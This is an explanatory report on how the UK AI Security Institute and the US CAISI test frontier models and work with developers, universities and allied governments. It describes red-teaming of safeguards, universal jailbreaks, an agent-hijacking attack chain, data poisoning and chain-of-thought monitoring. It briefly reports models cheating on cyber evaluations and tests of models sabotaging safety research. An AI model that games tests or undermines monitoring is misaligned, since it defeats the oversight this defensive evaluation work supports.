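# How UK and US AI safety bodies work with developers, universities and allied governments

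## National AI safety bodies and the partners they depend on

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies that study the risks of the most capable AI models. Much of their work is testing these models, including some that have not yet been released. Frontier developers, a small group of companies that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the models. British law does not require these companies to submit models for testing, and CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, so what either body learns about an unreleased model depends on what the company chooses to share.

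### The British institute

UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, dates from November 2023. The British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, prepared for the summit, listed the risks on the agenda as misuse, loss of control and societal harms. It also recorded that ministers had "encouraged" developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, and the government has relied mainly on encouragement ever since. The new institute was meant to give the government its own technical knowledge, so that ministers did not have to rely on the companies' claims about what their models could do.

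The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the department's secretary of state, renamed it. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its research has narrowed less than his statement suggested. Since the change, the institute has posted work on whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, models that flatter their users, and workplace productivity.

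The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, over £15 million for grants, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. It had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024. When DSIT (2026) published its annual report in July 2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Some of its leaders came from the companies whose models it examines. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

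### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute could not either.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), the center would remain within NIST and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented this as the old core mission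 continuing under a new name. That description fits the testing, but CAISI's other listed duties have a different emphasis.

The US centre received its third name in the autumn of 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order covers the official documents of every executive agency, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but it uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to define the new term. NIST's official page on the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK's AI Security Institute used the new name in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), posted on 12 October.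 The renaming seems to have changed nothing else. The centre's central task in 2025 was to help in "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems", and the same sentence now ends "commercial SI systems".

The rest of CAISI's mandate combines safety testing with industrial policy. NIST tells CAISI to evaluate "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. CAISI also assesses American adversaries' models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and tracks the state of international competition. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". UK AISI's published account of its work includes no comparable commercial brief, although the two bodies act as partners.

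The government technology outlet MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. CAISI's initial funding was far below the British £66 million. Congress provided up to $10 million for the original institute in the 2024 fiscal year, and EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, also gives an initial budget of $10 million. NIST's page on the centre does not give a current budget or headcount.

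### What an evaluation is

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or what it tends to do, under conditions that the tester sets. Companies run evaluations for many ordinary purposes, such as comparing how well two models write code. The most relevant evaluations here test whether a model has capabilities that could endanger the public, for instance by helping someone to develop a biological weapon or mount an advanced cyber-attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes procedures for these evaluations.

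In the simplest evaluations, the tester puts hundreds of questions to the model and a program marks the answers. Harder tests let the model act. A cyber evaluation may give it a command line and a practice computer to break into, or a simulated company network in which it has to chain together many steps of an attack. UK AISI built Inspect, software for running such tests, and released it for anyone to use in April 2024. Other evaluations measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. Others test what a model is inclined to do more than what it can do. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research if they had the chance.

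A score from any of these tests depends heavily on the set-up. A model that fails a hacking task with little computing power may succeed with more. When the AI Security Institute raised the computing caps in standard tests, both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed. In July 2026 the institute also disclosed that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. The tester may not have tried hard enough, or may not have had the right version of the model.

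### How much a tester gets to see

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters that block dangerous text and monitoring that flags suspicious users. The conclusions a tester can draw depend on whether these safeguards are on during the test and whether the tester can examine the model behind them.

| Access | What the tester works with | What the tester can find out |
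|---|---|---|
| The public product | The released model with its safeguards on, as any customer has it | How the product responds to ordinary and malicious users |
| An early version | A model not yet on sale, which the developer may still change | Whether there is a problem while there is time to fix it |
| A version with safeguards reduced | The same model with refusals, filters or monitoring weakened or off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
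| Internal documents, systems and staff | Test records, logs, monitoring tools and the people who built them | How the developer reached its conclusions, and whether its own controls work |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. If she asks the public product and it refuses, she finds out that the refusal held against that wording, but not how much virology the model has learned. With a version that has the refusals removed, she can collect its answers and have a virologist mark them. Poor answers would mean that a failure of the safeguards would do limited damage. If the answers are good, only the safeguards prevent the novice from getting expert help, and safeguards do fail. In February 2026, UK AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates prompts able to defeat the best-defended systems.

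A tester can get one level of access without first getting another. A company may share an early version of a model with every safeguard in place and no paperwork, or open its internal systems for a single project. UK AISI has had several kinds of access at different times. In November 2025 it published alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it reported on attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI at work. An outsider with an ordinary customer account could not have run the second project.

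Safety bodies can test open-weight models without depending on the developer for access. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 this way because the Chinese company Z.ai released its weights in June 2026. To test the strongest closed models, safety bodies still need the developers to give them access.

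Companies have reasons to limit what they show. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes auditors' access to logs, codebases and monitoring systems as improving assurance but also increasing security risk. The same trade-off applies to government testers, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model, or to a description of its weak points, gives a thief another possible route to it.

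### Specialists and allies

Testing a model well takes subject expertise as well as access. A biology evaluation needs people who know which laboratory steps beginners tend to get wrong, and a persuasion study needs psychologists and a large pool of volunteers. UK AISI has about 100 technical staff, too few to include a leading specialist in every such field, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it offers lower salaries than the private sector. Universities and research institutes already employ many of the people it needs. UK AISI works with them through grants and joint papers, such as a 2025 study of data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training material) with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The University of Bristol also houses Isambard-AI, a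 supercomputer in the public research computing pool to which UK AISI has priority access.

Other governments can supply additional trained staff and language skills that neither companies nor universities can. In the partnership they signed in April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and transfer staff. Language skills matter because a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Japanese or Swahili, and a tester in London may be unable to judge the answer. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Japan, Kenya, South Korea, France and Singapore among the ten members of the Network, the group of government AI institutes that has met since 2024 to compare methods.

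The AI Security Institute has argued that state-backed testers have a distinctive ability to bring national security knowledge into their evaluations. This is a good argument, because a test of whether a model could help to build a weapon is better if its author knows what real weapons programmes have struggled with, and much of that is secret. But being part of a government does not by itself give a testing body access to those secrets. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and has a mandate to coordinate with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. In June 2026, President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".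 NIST, CAISI's parent, had a consulting role in setting up the process.

### Memoranda, contracts and laws

Many of these relationships are based on a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate that is usually not legally binding. UK AISI signed a research MoU with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Government bodies also sign MoUs with each other. NIST lists one on evaluating AI during procurement, between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

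If a developer signed a contract to supply a model for testing and then refused, the government could sue and a court could award damages. Under an ordinary MoU, the government could complain or end its own side of the cooperation. A law would go further than either, because it would bind companies that had never agreed to anything and could penalise refusal. A document's title does not always determine whether it is binding, since courts look at the wording and at what the parties intended. An otherwise non-binding memorandum may also contain a binding confidentiality clause. American federal laboratories can also sign cooperative research and development agreements, which are more formal than MoUs, have a basis in statute and create obligations. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit.

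UK AISI has no statutory power to use if an understanding with a developer breaks down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it cannot compel a company to share a model, that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. The institute has not publicly asked for such a power. In its October 2026 post, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help the industry develop good practice. The section of the June 2026 American order on early federal access to powerful models also provides for voluntary cooperation, and it includes a clause against interpreting it as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

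Companies that grant access get expert testing that they don't have to organise themselves. NIST reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both described concrete security improvements that followed from CAISI's work with UK AISI. Voluntary access is arguably also better than compelled access, because a company that wants its flaws found will lend its engineers to the search, while one acting under orders may hand over the minimum. But voluntary access can fail for reasons unrelated to the tester or the company. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and British access lapsed for 17 days.

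## US testing agreements with frontier developers

CAISI announced its first agreements with frontier developers on 29 August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding on giving CAISI access to major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI and the companies would also jointly research how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI on suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

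Neither memorandum was legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. But the companies faced the prospect of binding rules. Pressure to regulate catastrophic AI risks was growing that summer, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) gave a controversial California bill as an example. Signing was a fairly easy way to show cooperation, although it let government scientists look for faults in a product before its launch.

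### From two developers to five

The agreements outlasted the administration that made them. CAISI went through large changes early in President Trump's second term but continued to test models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

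NIST described much the same access in May 2026 as in August 2024, but the stated purpose changed. In 2024 it wrote about safety research across a range of risk areas, and in 2026 about national security, classified testing and the state of international AI competition. The 2026 announcement did not mention Britain, although the UK and US institutes tested a Chinese model together that July. Almost everything publicly known about the terms comes from these two short announcements, so it is hard to tell how much the obligations changed, rather than just the wording.

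NIST's list of CAISI's updates, as it stood in early December 2026, shows no agreement with a sixth developer. There may be later signatories, because the list is incomplete. It lacks the 5 May announcement and at least one evaluation that CAISI published. In a letter of 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department about press reports that CAISI had removed documentation on its testing agreements, which might explain why the May announcement is missing. Meta and Nvidia are not among the announced partners, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names both among the companies carrying out the White House's September accord.

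A testing agreement did not protect Anthropic from the rest of the government. The Pentagon designated the company a security risk in March 2026, and federal judges backed the decision in April, CIO Dive reported. In the same article, Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, called the new agreements "political insurance" for businesses that buy from Google, Microsoft or xAI. Anthropic's experience suggests that such agreements offer little protection.

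On 12 June, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export-control law to require a licence for the public distribution of a frontier model. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Liccardo's office about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes the requirement. A developer can decline to sign an agreement with CAISI, but CAISI's parent department also claims authority over the release of the developer's products.

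### How a test runs

The developer first gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. NIST has not announced a minimum testing period or any requirement that the developer wait for the results before launch.

NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they do not always do so. In one published case, a joint assessment with UK AISI in July 2026, the testers ran American closed models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best of these models built attacks that could run any code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

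CAISI then sets the tasks. For its published tests of models acting on a computer, it has used an agent from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The agent lets the model choose an action, see the result and choose again until it finishes or uses up a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. CAISI has published these details for Chinese models but not for unreleased American models, which it may well test in the same way.

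Staff from other parts of the government can take part in the testing. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies, and evaluators from those agencies use it to give regular feedback. They can supply some of the national security knowledge that CAISI, as a small measurement body, lacks.

The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning computers and premises cleared for secret material, where the test questions and marking scheme can also be secret. CAISI's mandate gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so another agency presumably leads classified ones, though NIST has not explained how the work is divided.

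Since the summer, the federal government has had a second channel for testing the same models. The June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the framework was ready by its deadline. Tests under the framework measure cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI's mandate also covers biological and chemical risks. How the two channels share work is not public.

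The results go first to the developer. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI's work with UK AISI had already led to some in 2025. Officials also learn from the tests what the models can do. NIST has not mentioned any duty to tell the public. CAISI can keep assessing a model after its release. This matters because the developer may update the model or its safeguards, and outsiders may find uses that nobody tried beforehand.

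### What CAISI has published

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026 but had published only a handful. The reports on American models tested before release come from late 2024, when CAISI worked jointly with UK AISI. Its three other publications by May 2026 were all about Chinese models: one on a group of DeepSeek models in September 2025, one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. NIST gave the figure of 40 directly after describing the tests its agreements allow. If the figure covers only those tests, it excludes the Chinese evaluations, and the published share is even smaller.

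CAISI did not need anyone's agreement to test these Chinese models, because the developers had released the weights. The AI Action Plan also directs it to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

In that first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The largest gaps in capability were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In security tests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them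 from the user's task.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made it clear "that American AI dominates". Because CAISI has a mandate to promote American technology, readers might reasonably suspect it of finding what he wanted. Its later reports give some reassurance, since they include results that do not suit that message. In July 2026 CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack and jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, though NIST noted that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards.

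### DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best documented of the set. CAISI ran the model itself on rented cloud processors, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to rule out a faulty set-up, then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI had committed to its overall suite beforehand so that it could not pick tests by their results. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on six of the nine benchmarks, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

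| Benchmark | Task | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
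| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests but at least 33 points behind on the other three. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so their answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data, as can happen with public tests. For example, on the two software tests, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public one and by 34 on the private one. Leaked answers may not be the only reason for the difference. Opus 4.6 also does much worse on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, so PortBench may simply be harder, and a harder test spreads models further apart.

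To combine the scores, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from the design of school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimated model ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With that 460-point gap, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time.

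CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to match American models that were only two months old. CAISI's eight-month estimate depends on how it weighted the tests. Its five fields count equally, and DeepSeek's results in cyber and abstract reasoning each came from a single benchmark, so two tests determined two-fifths of its score. CAISI also ran only part of the cyber benchmark on DeepSeek and estimated the rest. More tests in those two fields might move the estimate by some months in either direction.

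The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model of similar performance cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

An outside laboratory with enough computing power could repeat most of this work by downloading the model, copying the settings and running the public benchmarks, and it could publish its results if they differed. Nobody outside the government and the developer can repeat CAISI's test of an unreleased American model.

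### The reported order to stop publishing

After the executive order of 2 June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which he asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its findings on frontier models where possible, following reports that it had been ordered to stop. Khanna's letter in August cited press reports that CAISI had been unable to publish assessments of models, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The reported order to stop publishing has not been made public.

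NIST's pages suggest there was no complete halt. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July. The list of updates also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, along with draft guidance on uplift studies and practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. If there was an order, it either lapsed or allowed work on Chinese models and general guidance. It would have made little visible difference to the public for American models, because CAISI had published no pre-release test of one since late 2024.

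However, it may have narrowed the reports on Chinese models. Khanna complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. In 2025, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The contents page of NIST's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 lists sections on overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards, but none on political content. This is consistent with Khanna's complaint, though CAISI may have had other priorities.

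### Secrecy and access

Critics object that secret, voluntary tests give the public little assurance. Someone deciding in December 2026 whether to trust a new American model cannot find out whether CAISI tested it, what the results were or whether the developer fixed any problems. The total of 40 evaluations indicates how much testing the centre did, but not how the models performed.

The newer cyber framework is even more secret. The White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Senate Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand had already asked how the government assesses frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration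 in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that the framework also has a design fault. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Her criticism does not extend to CAISI's agreements, but the public cannot check CAISI's unpublished results either.

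Outsiders must therefore rely on CAISI's independence, and there are reasons to worry about it. In a report carried by ABC News, two anonymous former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is still only $10 million a year. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days as director in the spring. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months. The Associated Press says that he resigned, while Khanna cites reports that the White House removed him. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

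The argument for secrecy is that developers would not give such deep access without it. A model with its safeguards removed is valuable to competitors and dangerous if misused, and a full account of what it can do would help attackers decide where to start. The June order promises developers confidentiality, protection of their intellectual property and safeguards against leaks by insiders. CAISI has gained deep access under its agreements, often receiving unreleased models and versions with weakened safeguards.

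This argument justifies keeping the details secret, but not everything. CAISI and UK AISI published results from pre-release tests in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI still renewed their agreements. In July 2026 the two institutes published average scores for American models with safeguards off, without explaining how to carry out any attack. CAISI could presumably also name the models it has tested, give the dates, and state whether any serious problem was unresolved at launch. Where even that would reveal too much, Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, and the agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

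It is harder to judge whether access also depends on consent, because CAISI has never had the power to compel a developer. Developers have also consented under some pressure. The first agreements came during a campaign for regulation, and the May 2026 announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. OpenAI does not seem to fear a stronger tester, since it has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

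## UK testing and research with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

UK AISI measures what models can do and also tries to break the safeguards that stop people from misusing them. It has done this for long periods with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI has worked with both companies too. This work is called red-teaming, which means searching for weaknesses in a system on its owner's behalf so that the owner can fix them. Both companies published accounts of it on 12 September 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In a shorter post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems.

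Much of the effort went into finding universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than one harmful answer because whoever has it can keep asking questions.

### What the testers could see

UK AISI began working on OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, focusing on biological misuse. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and GPT-5, the company's next main model. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It switched off individual protections so the testers could attack one layer at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers could also read the reasoning written by the AI models OpenAI uses to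 monitor conversations.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. The institutes tested it on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied set-ups ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so the testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. It also gave them details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests it prohibits. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, which helped them judge how close a failed attack had come to succeeding.

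A real attacker would have none of the help UK AISI had, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for an outsider to discover. A successful attack in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the public is in danger. It is more informative when UK AISI's attack fails, because an outsider would probably fail too.

### From findings to fixes

UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. They met about once a week from May until after the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI's engineers took part directly. When a result made it necessary, OpenAI built a special configuration for the next test.

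UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes to the product's engineering, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of the classifiers. One group of flaws in the product's configuration let harmful material in or out without triggering any check. The testers found these by attacking the whole product, and would probably have missed them if they had tested the model alone.

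The institutes had daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases and held frequent technical meetings. They found that certain false statements could mislead the early classifiers, and that the classifiers did not recognise some harmful material in disguised form. Anthropic patched the weakness to false statements and improved detection of disguised material. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards because it decided that a patch would leave related attacks open. The testers also built software that improves weak attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still working on the software's latest result in September 2025. Anthropic did not separate UK AISI's findings from CAISI's.

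It is hard to tell how much safer the products became. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI reasoned that its monitoring would probably flag real attackers while they were still developing an attack, and eventually lead to a ban. This is plausible, but bans were turned off during the tests, and OpenAI gave no figures for how quickly they take effect.

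Neither company published a before-and-after measurement. UK AISI confirmed that it had received in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but it reported no results of its own and referred readers to the companies' posts. Most public information about the repairs therefore comes from the companies that made them.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-documented contribution came in July 2025, when it found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Early access had helped it understand how the product worked before it attacked the released version. Under certain conditions, the vulnerabilities would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

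CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It later found that it could combine the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. Conventional security auditors might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a test of the model's behaviour might not have found them at all. CAISI's team had expertise in both security and model testing.

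This case also shows why it helps to test a system more than once. CAISI learned the design from an early version, found the flaws in a later one and then revised its first conclusion. A single test with a fixed deadline might have ended before that. Repeated rounds also let testers check whether a repair works and whether it has created a new weakness. Both companies wrote that sustained work was more productive than one-off tests. Anthropic uses public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, to collect many varied flaws, and relies on specialist teams for subtle ones.

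A continuing programme has no obvious point at which testers would give an overall judgement of a model. A tester who examines a model just before launch can warn that a serious flaw remains, and the company then has to decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI wrote that its work with UK AISI was not tied to an individual launch. Neither company reported that the institutes had advised for or against releasing anything. Weekly or daily contact with one developer also takes up specialists who could be testing another developer's models.

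### The research agreement with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI on testing since November 2023, and in December 2025 the two also agreed to do research together. The British government announced two documents on 11 December. The wider one is between Google and DSIT, the institute's parent department. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments.

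The second document is a research MoU between Google DeepMind and UK AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for three topics:

- **Monitoring a model's reasoning.** Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. If this text reflects how the model reaches its answer, a monitor could read it and notice harmful intentions before the model acts. Google DeepMind and UK AISI had already worked on the idea with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, in a paper that called it a "new and fragile opportunity".
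- **Social and emotional effects.** A model can follow its instructions correctly and still behave in ways that harm a person's wellbeing. Google DeepMind calls this socioaffective misalignment. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to avoid other people would be an example.
- **Effects on the economy.** The researchers plan to simulate real work tasks, which experts will score and validate. They will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity, to help predict long-term effects on the labour market.

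UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first and third as initial topics. The work on social and emotional effects may have started later.

Google DeepMind offers UK AISI access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. UK AISI describes the sharing of data and ideas as two-way, and both sides supply researchers. William Isaac, a principal scientist at the company, said in an interview that no money changes hands (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). UK AISI gets material that most outside researchers never see. Google DeepMind gets help from government scientists and, presumably, some added credibility for the results.

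The partners promised joint reports and publications, but there is little public sign of them so far. No title or summary in the AI Security Institute's list of posts about its work up to 26 October 2026 mentions new joint research with Google DeepMind. The institute did publish on related subjects, including a pilot study of AI and workplace productivity, carried out with a government unit, in February and a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee in May. The list covers "many" of the institute's findings, so joint papers may have appeared elsewhere. Ten months is also a short time for research on long-term changes in the labour market.

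The institute has since made similar arrangements with other companies. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards and to research how society can withstand AI's effects.

### What the institute has reported about new models

UK AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. Late that year it published the results of tests it had run with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before each model was released. The results it published on named models in 2026 are mostly about hacking, and the table gives the main ones for Anthropic and OpenAI.

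| Results public | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Much better at multi-step attacks, but could not complete a simulated industrial network |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | About level with Mythos Preview, and the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Both came close to completing the company attack in a comparison with open-weight models |
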